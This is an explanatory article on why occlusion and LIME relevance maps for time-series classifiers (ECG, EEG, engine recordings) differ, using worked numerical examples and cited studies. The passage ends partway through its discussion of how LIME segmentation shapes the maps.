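# Why Occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM Disagree About Where a Time-Series Classifier Looks

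## Time-series classifiers and the maps that explain them

A time series is a list of measurements in the order they were taken, such as the voltage between electrodes on a patient's chest or the noise of a running engine. A time-series classifier is a program that assigns such a list to a class, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "faulty engine". Many of these programs are neural networks, and people can't read the reasons for a decision directly from a network's internal numbers. Researchers have therefore borrowed methods from image recognition that mark which moments of the signal counted towards the decision. Three common ones are occlusion, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). The three often mark different moments, even on the same classifier and the same signal.

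### From signal to class

*Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) formally describes the classifier as a function that maps a series to a probability distribution over the possible classes. The series may have one channel, such as an engine microphone, or several parallel channels.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is of the second kind. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, fed their convolutional networks one representative heartbeat per ECG, recorded at 500 readings per second through eight leads, each giving a different electrical view of the heart. They trained a separate network for each of nine diagnoses, and each network estimated the probability that the patient had that condition. Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, trained two larger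 models on more than a million ECGs to recognise 77 heart conditions at once. One model learned from labelled recordings alone, while the other trained first on unlabelled recordings and then on labelled ones.

### Inside a convolutional network

A one-dimensional convolutional network uses filters, which are short rows of weights that slide along the signal. At each position, the network multiplies the readings under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. With three weights of 1/3 each and a constant of zero, this gives a moving average. Training finds weights that are more useful for telling the classes apart. A function called a ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The output is a new time series, called the filter's feature map. Because the weights are the same at every position, the filter responds to the same shape wherever it occurs.

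To illustrate the arithmetic, we use a made-up engine recording of 20 readings, all zero except for a knock that jumps at step 8 and then fades. The network has a single filter of length two, with weights −1 and 1 and a constant of −5, so the filter computes the rise from one step to the next and subtracts 5.

| Step | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
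| Rise since the step before | 0 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Feature map (rise minus 5, negatives set to zero) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cell of this feature map depends on two readings, and that stretch of input is the cell's receptive field. Stacking layers widens it. A standard network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested has three convolutional layers with filters of length 8, 5 and 3, which move one step at a time. The first layer covers 8 readings, the second adds 4 and the third adds 2, so a cell in the last feature maps depends on 14 readings. On an ECG with 500 readings per second, that is 28 milliseconds, much shorter than a heartbeat's main spike. The receptive field grows much faster in networks that shorten the series between layers. Arends and colleagues used filters of length 7 and halved the time axis every two layers. By the same arithmetic, a cell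 after twelve such layers depends on at least about 750 readings, or 1.5 seconds of signal.

Next, the network has to turn its feature maps into a decision. In global average pooling it replaces each feature map by its average over time. It then multiplies each average by a weight that belongs to the class, adds the results together and adds a constant. The sum is the logit, the raw score for that class:

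$$z_c = b_c + \sum_m w_m^c \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_m(t)$$

Here $A_m(t)$ is the value of feature map $m$ at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, $w_m^c$ is the weight of map $m$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ is the constant. In the engine example the average is 1/20. With a weight of 80 and a constant of −2, the logit for "knock" is 80/20 − 2 = 2. For a silent recording, the logit is −2.

A logit can be any number, so the network converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. With two classes and one logit, the formula is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With more classes, the softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to 1. The knock gets a probability of 0.88 and the silent recording 0.12.

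Because of this squeeze, equal changes in the logit do not make equal changes in the probability. A fall of 4 in the logit takes the engine network's probability from 0.88 to 0.12, but the same fall from a logit of 8 would take it only from 0.9997 to 0.982. Anyone measuring how much a piece of evidence counted therefore has to choose between the two scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) choose the logit in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods.

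Averaging also discards position. A knock at step 15 would have produced the same logit, so the output doesn't show where the knock was, and anyone who wants to know has to reconstruct its position.

### Relevance maps and two ways to make them

The usual way to explain a time-series classifier's prediction is with a relevance map, also known as a saliency map, attribution map or heatmap. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) defines it as one relevance score for every time point in every channel. A ten-second ECG with eight leads and 500 readings per second would get 40,000 scores, which software normally displays as colours over the signal. Some maps use signed scores. In the definition that *TimeSliver* (2026) adopts, a positive score measures how far a time point pushes the prediction towards the predicted class, and a negative score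 measures how far it pushes the prediction away.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods for explaining convolutional networks on time series into two families.

Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. They don't use the classifier's internals, so they work on any type of model, but they have to run it many times. Occlusion blanks out one stretch of the signal at a time and records how far the score falls. LIME blanks out many random combinations of stretches and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the resulting scores.

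Gradient methods use derivatives, which give the rate at which the logit would change if one value inside the network changed very slightly. In the engine network, the derivative of the logit with respect to any cell of the feature map is 80/20 = 4. One forward pass and one backward pass yield all the derivatives, but the method needs access to the network's interior, and the network has to be differentiable. Grad-CAM uses these derivatives to weight the feature maps of a chosen layer, then sums the weighted maps into a single curve over time.

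Theissler and colleagues divide the methods slightly differently, into three classes, but they also put Grad-CAM with the gradient methods and group LIME and occlusion together in another class. This division reflects at least one real difference. Blanking a stretch of the series is a large change to the input, while a derivative describes the effect of a tiny one, so the two need not agree. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that every method rests on assumptions, because it defines importance through choices such as what to compare the input with, and that its map is meaningful only relative to those choices.

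### What the model used, and where the pattern is

People use relevance maps to answer two different questions, often without saying which. The first is what the model relied on. A map that answers this correctly is faithful, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines as accurately reflecting the model's behaviour for the given input. The second is which part of the signal contains the pattern that puts it in its class. This is localisation, and checking it requires a reference from outside the model, such as a doctor's annotation or a pattern the experimenter inserted. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) therefore scores localisation only on synthetic data, where the true location is known.

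The engine example shows how the two differ. The knock occupies steps 8 to 13. Suppose one map spreads its relevance evenly over those six steps and another puts all of it on step 8.

The even map locates the knock perfectly, while the other map misses five of its six steps. Setting steps 9 to 13 to zero leaves the rise at step 8 intact, so the feature map does not change and the logit stays at exactly 2. If only step 8 is set to zero instead, the largest remaining rise is 5, from step 8 to step 9. This is not enough to overcome the constant of −5, so the logit drops to −2 and the network no longer detects a knock. The network therefore uses only the first edge of the knock, not the rest. The map with all its relevance on step 8 shows this faithfully, while the even map shows where the knock is but misrepresents which part of it the network uses.

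The problem is worse when the model relies on something outside the pattern. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in a classifier for left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. Cardiologists look for it chiefly in the QRS complex, the tall spike of a heartbeat. The classifier also received the patient's age and sex, and the team's own explanation method could rank these alongside regions of the signal. Age ranked first in 62.5% of 40 examples. Including age in the ranking reduced the share of examples in which the region a cardiologist would expect ranked first from 57.5% to 32.5%, while the faithfulness score barely changed (0.598 before, 0.597 after). A separate check supports the ranking: replacing only the age with a typical value changed the model's log-odds by 1.149 on average. The explanation was therefore right to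 point away from the QRS complex, and a map restricted to the signal could not have shown the relevance of age.

An improvement on one question also does not carry over to the other. The clearest recent case is an image study, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026), which trained a network to classify brain tumours from MRI scans with and without an added objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the added objective, the share of scans in which the map's highest point fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one did not change, and the changes were no larger than the spread between test splits. This is less surprising because earlier work had shown that a model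 can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the scan that contain no tumour.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines a third property, plausibility, as how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that if a model works in a strange way, a faithful map of it will look strange too, and anyone who grades maps by how sensible they look will give that map a low score.

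### Why a bad map is hard to spot in a signal

With photographs, a quick look at least catches the worst failures. Theissler and colleagues give the example of a rooster, where any viewer can see that the evidence makes sense if the map highlights the comb. Someone without training in the domain cannot check a highlighted stretch of sensor data this way. Rojat and colleagues suggest that this is because people live with sound and movement all the time but are not used to seeing them drawn as a curve. They therefore expect judging by eye to be less useful for time series.

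One exception is GunPoint, a well-known dataset that tracks the hand of an actor who either draws a replica gun or just points a finger. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues applied class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, to two networks trained on it, the maps highlighted the steep parts, where the hand moves up or down, and not the flat plateau in the middle. Readers can make sense of these maps because they can imagine the movement. Engine noise is harder to interpret, and FordA, a public collection of engine recordings on which Menadjiev and colleagues also tested their method, has no annotated regions.

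Even experts may struggle to interpret these maps. Theissler and colleagues describe a study in which two doctors found the highlighted parts of ECGs medically meaningless, because the highlights never covered a whole interval of the kind doctors read. That model used attention, a different technique from the three here, but a map from any of them could break up an interval in the same way. The problem is harder with newer ECG models, which predict things like high potassium or the risk of death. Doctors do not traditionally diagnose these from an ECG, as *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* points out, so it is unclear what a sensible highlight would look like.

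Sometimes the evidence a classifier uses isn't located at any particular time. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a tiny network by hand to separate slow waves, around 1 Hz, from faster ones, around 4 Hz. It has a low-pass filter and a high-pass filter, followed by a ReLU and average pooling, so they knew in advance that the correct explanation was the wave's frequency. A gradient-based map over time highlighted points at regular intervals along the wave, which were hard to interpret. When they computed the map over frequencies instead, it singled out the 1 Hz component for one class and the 4 Hz component for the other. It isn't really meaningful to ask where in time the evidence for such a class lies, but a method that produces maps over time will still produce one.

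Disagreement between methods can therefore go unnoticed. The conflict is obvious if one map of a photograph marks the rooster and another marks the fence, but two maps that mark different bends of an ECG can both look plausible, especially when the reader sees only one of them. Arends and colleagues complain that medical researchers rarely test such maps beyond a few illustrative examples because they assume that a map that looks right can be trusted. They compared twelve methods, including Grad-CAM but not LIME or occlusion, and found uniformly low correlations between maps from different families of methods.

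## Occlusion: removing one window at a time

Occlusion is the simplest of the three methods. It blanks out one window of the signal at a time and records how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to know whether an image classifier relies on the object itself or on its surroundings, so they slid a grey square over the picture and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

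In another of their photos, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the text on a car, but covering the wheel lowered the score most. The part of the input that activates a network most is therefore not always the part its decision depends on, and occlusion measures only how much the decision depends on each part.

### From windows to a map

On a time series, the grey square becomes a run of consecutive time steps. The user chooses how many steps to blank at once (the width), how far to move the window each time (the stride) and what to put in the gap (the fill value). If $f(x)$ is the score of the chosen class and $x^{(k)}$ is the signal with window $W_k$ filled in, the drop for that window is

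$$d_k = f(x) - f(x^{(k)})$$

When the windows overlap, each time step belongs to several of them, and its relevance is the average of their drops:

$$R(t) = \frac{1}{|K_t|}\sum_{k \in K_t} d_k, \qquad K_t = \{k : t \in W_k\}$$

Captum, a widely used explanation library, places the first occlusion window at the start of the signal and cuts the last one short if it would run past the end. The stride can't be larger than the window's width, since some steps would then never be blanked. By default, Captum moves the window one step at a time and fills it with zeros.

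The score can be the logit or the probability. The Xplique library's documentation, *Occlusion sensitivity*, defines the method with the logit, while Zeiler and Fergus used the probability. The choice matters most when the classifier gives one class a probability close to 1.

A signal of $T$ steps has $(T-w)/s + 1$ windows of width $w$ at stride $s$, with the division rounded up. The classifier runs once for each window and once on the intact signal. For 500 steps and a width of 50, a stride of 1 gives 451 windows and 452 forward passes, while a stride of 25 gives 19 windows and 20 passes. Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2022) point out in *TimeREISE* that the amount of computation grows with the length of the signal if the width stays the same. It also grows with the number of channels if the user blanks each channel separately.

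*ConvTimeNet* (2019) is an early example of occlusion on time series. It used Two Patterns, a dataset of artificial signals containing two events, each either an "up" or a "down". The class is the combination, such as up-down. The paper slid a window one tenth as long as the signal along a test example and set the readings inside it to zero. The probability of the predicted class fell sharply whenever the window covered one of the two events. This is encouraging, but it is a single example on an easy dataset, and the paper calls the analysis preliminary.

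Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, applied occlusion to a network that detects depression from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The data came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. Each input was a two-second segment with 19 channels and 400 readings per channel. Šarčević and Frid blanked 50 readings (a quarter of a second) of one channel at a time and moved the window by 25 readings, which gives 15 windows per channel and 285 per segment.

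In a preliminary analysis, though, they found that relevance over time was unstable and showed no short-term patterns that held across subjects, so they averaged the relevance over time and reported mainly which electrodes and frequency bands mattered. Perhaps the signs of depression in these recordings are rhythms rather than events, as in the hand-built network of Kechris and colleagues. If so, there was no single moment for occlusion to find, whatever the window width.

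### Width and stride

The engine network from the previous section shows how the settings affect a map. It uses only the jump at step 8, so any window that fills step 8 with zeros lowers the logit by 4, and all other windows leave it unchanged.

| Step | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Relevance, width 1, stride 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
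| Relevance, width 3, stride 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Relevance, width 3, stride 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With a window width of 3, steps 6 and 7 get some relevance even though they are silent and blanking them alone changes nothing. This is because they share a window with step 8, and occlusion assigns each window's full drop to every step in it. In general, the relevance of a single decisive step spreads over $w-1$ steps on either side. For a width of 50 on an ECG with 500 readings per second, that is almost a tenth of a second in each direction.

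With a stride of 1, the peak is still in the right place. With a stride of 3, the windows don't overlap, so steps 7, 8 and 9 form a block with exactly the same relevance. The position of this block depends on where the first window starts. Šarčević and Frid chose a stride of half the width to avoid abrupt jumps between neighbouring windows. Overlap helps some steps more than others. With a width of 50 and a stride of 1, a step in the middle of the signal gets an average over 50 windows, but the first step belongs to only one.

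Some studies skip the averaging and plot each drop at the position of its window, as Zeiler and Fergus did. In the engine example, with width 3 and stride 1, plotting each drop at the middle of its window would give a flat block over steps 7 to 9 instead of a peak at step 8. So two people can run occlusion with identical settings and publish maps of different shapes.

A narrower window reduces smearing but can miss evidence spread over a longer time. Suppose a detector checks whether the average of 100 readings is above 0.5, and all 100 readings are 1. Replacing 10 of them with zeros lowers the average to 0.9, and replacing 40 lowers it to 0.6. Neither changes the decision, wherever the window lies, so the map is zero everywhere. The window must cover at least 50 readings to change the decision and show that the detector uses this stretch.

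PyTorch's image tutorial, *Model Interpretability using Captum*, advises using a window large enough to change how the object looks. The right size is harder to judge in a signal. *SSET* (2024), which describes a related method, measured how long a stretch must be to change the prediction of a classifier that recognises emotions from bodily signals. The most common length was 11 steps (a little over a second) on one dataset and 8 steps (less than a second) on another. If the length of the pattern isn't known in advance, it's probably best to run occlusion at several widths. Mercier and colleagues do this in their own method by combining masks of different sizes.

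### What to put in the gap

*timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč et al., 2020) notes that most classifiers can't handle a shortened signal or one with missing values, so something has to fill the blanked window. Zero is the usual choice, but whether it means "no signal", as people often say, depends on how the data was prepared.

In *ConvTimeNet*, every series has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so zero is the series' own average. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) also treats zero as the sample mean because its series are standardised. Šarčević and Frid standardised each channel with the mean and spread of the training data, so their zero is the channel's average over many people and may differ from the average of the segment in question. In *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*,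 Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023) rescaled each channel to run from −1 to 1. Zero is then halfway between the lowest and highest values, which is far from the resting level in a mostly flat signal with tall spikes.

The wrong fill value can make a map badly misleading. Suppose the engine recorder adds 10 to every reading. The network responds only to rises, so its logit is still 2 (counting no rise at the first step). If we fill the silent steps 15 to 17 with zeros, the reading jumps from 0 back to 10 at step 18. The network responds as it would to a second, much louder knock, and the logit rises to 22. Zeroing steps 8 to 10, where the real knock begins, makes the reading jump from 0 to 13 at step 11 and raises the logit to 30. The drops are −20 and −28, so the map wrongly shows the real knock as strong evidence against a knock. A fill value of 10 gives the correct drops, 0 and 4.

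When a signal's mean isn't zero, the mean is a safer constant to fill the window with than zero. Suffian, Mammone and colleagues (2026) give it as their example of a fill in *EEGDecoder-x*, where they used occlusion to check gradient-based maps of a network that tells Alzheimer's disease, Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease and healthy EEGs apart. But the signal is rarely at its mean right at the window's edges, so a mean fill usually still leaves steps there, though smaller ones than a zero fill would. A network may react to these steps if it has learned filters that respond to sudden changes, as many networks do.

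Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with random pixels as early as 2014, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). For time series, Mujkanovic and colleagues describe filling the window with a mean or with noise around that mean. The mean can be a single number for the whole dataset or a separate number for each time step, averaged over many series. Separate numbers make sense only if the series line up in time, as heartbeats do when each is cut out around its main spike. Noise avoids a long flat line but adds dozens of small jumps to a smooth signal. Mujkanovic and colleagues concede that no fill is entirely free of information and that the model may treat any fill as evidence for some class.

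Another option is to draw a straight line from the last reading before the window to the first one after it. This takes almost no computation and avoids sudden jumps at the window's edges. In the engine example, it gives the right answer with or without the added 10. But it can also restore the evidence it was meant to remove. The knock fades by 1 at each step, so if the window covers steps 10 and 11, the line runs from 5 at step 9 to 2 at step 12 and fills in 4 and 3, the original readings. The input is unchanged, so the drop is zero for any network, even one that detects knocks by the way they fade.

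### Signals the network has never seen

Even a fill without visible edges can produce a signal that doesn't occur in reality. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) notes that changing a time series at one point may require matching changes at others to keep the pattern realistic. For example, blanking the main spike of a heartbeat but leaving the wave that follows it produces a beat that is unlikely to appear in the classifier's training data.

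Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. Nothing in training makes a network behave sensibly on them, so the drop in its score combines the effect of losing the evidence in the window with the network's response to an unfamiliar signal, and the two can't be separated from the drop alone. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of methods that blank parts of the signal, and concludes that the classifier's outputs on such inputs are unreliable.

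Meng and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement values matters on time series. They trained recurrent networks on datasets from a public archive, then replaced a random 20% or 50% of the values in each test series with zeros, noise or plausible values from a generative model. They repeated this 50 times and measured how often the classifier still predicted the right class. Overall, accuracy was higher with the generated values than with zeros or noise, although the share of replaced values was the same. This suggests that the replacement values affect accuracy in addition to the loss of information.

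The result supports the worry, but less directly than it seems to. The generative model learned to reconstruct hidden values from the surrounding ones, so its fills may have raised accuracy partly by restoring the missing evidence and not only by looking normal. The one exception was the InsectWingbeat dataset, where zeros did better. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is because 57% of its values were missing and they had filled them with zeros before training, so the classifier had been trained on many zeros. That is plausible, but zeros did worse on the SpokenArabicDigits dataset, which had the same share of missing values.

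Several methods make the blanked signals more realistic, but each has drawbacks. The simplest is to copy the window from another real recording. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend this fill as easy to interpret, because the map then shows what distinguishes the signal from that recording. However, the map may leave out evidence the two recordings share, and the copied piece may not join up with the rest of the signal. A different recording would also give a different map, so it makes sense to average over several. The time-series library described in tint's *Attribution Methods* has a version of occlusion that draws its fills from a dataset and lets the user set the number of draws per window. Ten draws for each of the 451 windows would require 4,510 passes instead of 451, plus one for the intact signal.

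Generated fills take more work. Instead of the score for a single filled-in signal, Meng and colleagues use the average over everything that could plausibly have been in the window, given the rest of the signal:

$$f(x_{\setminus W}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_W \sim p(\tilde{x}_W \mid x_{\setminus W})}\left[f(\tilde{x}_W, x_{\setminus W})\right]$$

Here $x_{\setminus W}$ is the signal outside the window and $\tilde{x}_W$ is a possible content for it. Nobody knows the true distribution $p$, so they trained a generative model for each dataset to approximate it. Even after training, giving LIME generated fills instead of zeros raised the time per explanation from 5.6 to 10.9 seconds on one dataset and from 29.3 to 29.9 seconds on another.

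It's not clear that generated fills improve the maps. Meng and colleagues counted how many values they had to replace, starting with the most relevant, before the prediction changed. Using generated fills in LIME lowered this number from 108.5 to 93.3 on CharacterTrajectories but raised it from 23.5 to 44 on InsectWingbeat.

Generated fills also don't always join smoothly with the data around them. *SPLICE* (2026), which presents a method for filling gaps in records of electricity use, measured how abruptly the curve bends where the gap begins. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the data, the average over nine datasets was 0.158, with individual datasets ranging from 0.016 to 0.517. Real electricity use also changes abruptly, so the model doesn't cause all of this bending, but a classifier could still react to it.

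A realistic fill also changes what occlusion measures. A constant fill shows how the network's output would change if the window were flat, while a generated fill shows how it would change if the window followed a typical pattern for such signals. If the generator can infer from the rest of a heartbeat that a spike belongs in the gap, it will draw one, and the window will get little relevance even if the network relies on the spike.

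One could also include blanked signals in the training data, so that they no longer fall outside the training distribution. This requires access to the training process, and the resulting map explains the retrained classifier, not the one already in use.

### Negative values and missing combinations

A negative value means that the score went up when the window was blanked. That part of the signal may have been counting against the class, or the fill may have created new evidence for the class, as it did for the engine with the added 10. A second run with a different fill helps to tell the two apart, because a real effect should remain, while the −20 in that example would disappear.

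When relevance is measured by probability, a window can also get a negative score because it contains evidence for another class. Suppose two classes both have a logit of 1, so each has a probability of 0.5, and the window contains evidence only for the second class. Blanking the window lowers the second logit to 0 and leaves the first at 1. The probability of the first class rises to 0.73, so the window's relevance for that class is −0.23. Its relevance measured by the logit is zero, because the first logit did not change.

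The signs of two occlusion scores are comparable only if both were computed with the same order of subtraction. *ConvTimeNet* subtracts the original score from the new one, so important windows get negative values. Šarčević and Frid used absolute values, which don't distinguish evidence for depression from evidence against it.

The last limitation, which doesn't depend on the fill, is that occlusion removes only one window at a time, so it can't measure the combined effect of several windows. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if all three are 1. For the input 0, 0, 1 it outputs 0. Changing only the first or only the second input to 1 leaves the output at 0, so both get a relevance of zero, even though changing both together makes the output 1. Similarly, if a recording contains two knocks and each is loud enough on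 its own to produce the classifier's output, removing either one can leave that output unchanged, so neither knock appears relevant.

Occlusion also makes the opposite error on the same classifier. For the input 1, 1, 1 the classifier outputs 1, and setting any one of the inputs to 0 lowers the output to 0. Each input therefore gets a relevance of 1, and the three relevances add up to 3, although the output can fall by only 1. This means the values in an occlusion map are not shares of the score, and adding them up over a stretch of signal does not give the effect of removing that stretch.

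Finding such combinations requires blanking several windows at once. A 500-step signal cut into 20 windows of 25 steps has 190 pairs of windows and more than a million combinations in total. That is too many to try for most classifiers, so LIME tries a random sample of them.

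## LIME: fitting a simple model to many partly blanked signals

LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the classifier's scores on many randomly blanked signals, and the surrogate's coefficients form LIME's map. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* and demonstrated it on text and photographs. LIME switches words on and off in a text, and patches of similar pixels in a photograph. A signal has no such obvious units, so much of the later work on LIME for time series is about where to divide the signal.

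### From masks to coefficients

For a signal, the method has seven steps:

1. Cut the signal into segments. The 20 engine readings could become five segments of four steps each.
2. Draw random masks. A mask is a row of ones and zeros, one for each segment, where 1 means on and 0 means off. The mask (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) keeps the first, second and fifth segments.
3. Fill the segments that are off, for example with zeros.
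4. Run the classifier on each partly blanked signal and record the score.
5. Give each of these samples a weight that depends on how close it is to the original signal.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from the masks.
7. Give every time step the coefficient of its segment.

In the engine example, the jump at step 8 lies in the second segment, which covers steps 5 to 8. Every mask that keeps this segment gives a logit of 2, and every mask that blanks it gives −2. A linear model fits these logits exactly, with a constant of −2, a coefficient of 4 for the second segment and coefficients of 0 for the rest. The map is therefore 4 at steps 5 to 8 and 0 everywhere else.

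Most classifiers don't allow a perfect fit, so step 6 looks for the coefficients with the smallest weighted squared error:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $d$ the number of segments, $x_i$ the $i$-th partly blanked signal, $\pi_i$ its weight, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if segment $j$ is on in that sample. The last term is the ridge penalty, which keeps the coefficients small. The lasso penalty uses $|\beta_j|$ instead of $\beta_j^2$ and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues used lasso to pick a fixed number of units and then fitted the coefficients of those units without a penalty.

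The penalty can change the map. Captum uses lasso with a strength of 0.01. With many samples, this moves every coefficient about 0.04 towards zero and sets smaller ones to zero. It makes almost no difference to the map for the engine network's logit, where the one important coefficient is 4. But if the score is a probability, as it was for Ribeiro and colleagues, a segment that changes it by three percentage points disappears from the map.

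The weights come from a formula called the proximity kernel. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, give the version in the standard image software:

$$\pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad D_i=1-\sqrt{1-t_i}$$

Here $t_i$ is the share of segments that are off, $D_i$ is the cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones, and $\nu$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. A sample's weight is 0.99 with one segment in 20 off, 0.50 with half off, and 0.02 with nine tenths off.

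### An average over half-blanked signals

In both the image software and Captum, each segment has a one-in-two chance of being on. A typical mask therefore blanks about half the signal. With 20 segments, 74% of masks blank between 8 and 12 of them, and only about one in 800 blanks three or fewer. (The original paper also draws the number of units to keep at random, so lightly and heavily blanked samples are equally common.)

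The kernel is meant to keep the explanation local, but it can't make up for how few samples are close to the original signal. Among 1,000 samples, there might be one with three segments off, at a weight of 0.95, and hundreds with about ten off, at weights around 0.50, so the hundreds determine the fit. A much narrower kernel would make LIME behave more like occlusion, but it would also leave very few samples with enough weight to affect the fit.

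Captum's default kernel is even weaker. It has a width of 1 and compares the signals instead of the masks. With a zero fill, even a completely blanked signal gets a weight of 0.61, so near and distant samples count almost equally in the fit.

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what the coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. For a very wide kernel, the result is simple:

$$\beta_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big)$$

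Since each segment is on half the time, the LIME coefficient for segment $j$ equals the average score with that segment on minus the average score with it off. In both averages, about half of the other segments are blanked too. Occlusion computes the same difference with all the other segments left on.

If a recording contains two knocks and either is enough for the decision, some of LIME's masks remove both, so LIME can give both some relevance, whereas occlusion gives them none. The disadvantage is that LIME measures the effect of a heartbeat's main spike mostly on beats that are missing many of their other parts.

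For a linear score, none of this matters. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the coefficient of a segment is then

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of steps in the segment, $\lambda_u$ the classifier's weight for step $u$, $\xi_u$ the reading and $\bar\xi_u$ its fill value. The kernel width doesn't appear in this formula, and occlusion of the same segment with the same fill gives exactly the same number. The two methods can only differ on the same segments, apart from sampling noise and the penalty, if the score is not linear in the masks.

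LIME also seems to agree less with gradient methods when the network is more nonlinear. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients, which averages the network's derivatives along a straight path from the filled input to the original and multiplies them by the change in the input. They took the five highest-scoring patches from each method and divided the number of shared patches by the number of distinct patches across both lists. The result was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a 159-layer image network, compared with about 0.05 for random lists. The two networks classified different sets of images, so depth may not explain the whole gap. Grad-CAM might agree with LIME even less, because it uses derivatives only at the original input.

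### Where the cuts fall

The engine network shows how much LIME's map depends on the choice of segments. When blanked segments are filled with zeros, the network's logit is exactly linear in the masks for each of the four segmentations below. The maps therefore have no sampling noise, and each is correct for its segments.

| Step | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
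| Reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Segments of four steps | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Segments of five steps | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts at the knock's start and end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Single steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With segments of four steps, the map marks three silent steps and misses most of the knock. If the segments are instead cut at the start and end of the knock, the map covers it exactly. The network uses only the first edge, so this map is misleading even though it looks like the best one. Segments that follow visible shapes produce maps that follow the same shapes, which helps localisation but not necessarily faithfulness.

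Single steps give the most faithful map here only because this network relies on a single reading. A detector might instead output 1 if a whole pattern is intact and 0 otherwise. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, with a wide kernel, each of the $p$ segments containing part of the pattern then gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. The last column below, derived from the same setup, gives the share of the variation in the scores that the linear model accounts for.

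| Segments containing part of the pattern | Masks that leave it intact | Coefficient of each segment | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.25 | 43% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.06 | 16% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.002 | 1% |

If LIME treats each time step as a separate segment, a ten-step pattern almost never survives masking intact. With 25 masks, there is a 98% chance that none of them preserves the whole pattern. The detector then outputs 0 for every sample, and the map is zero everywhere.

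If even one step of the pattern crosses into the next segment, both segments get 0.5. With equal windows of 25 steps, an 11-step pattern at a random position crosses a border 40% of the time.

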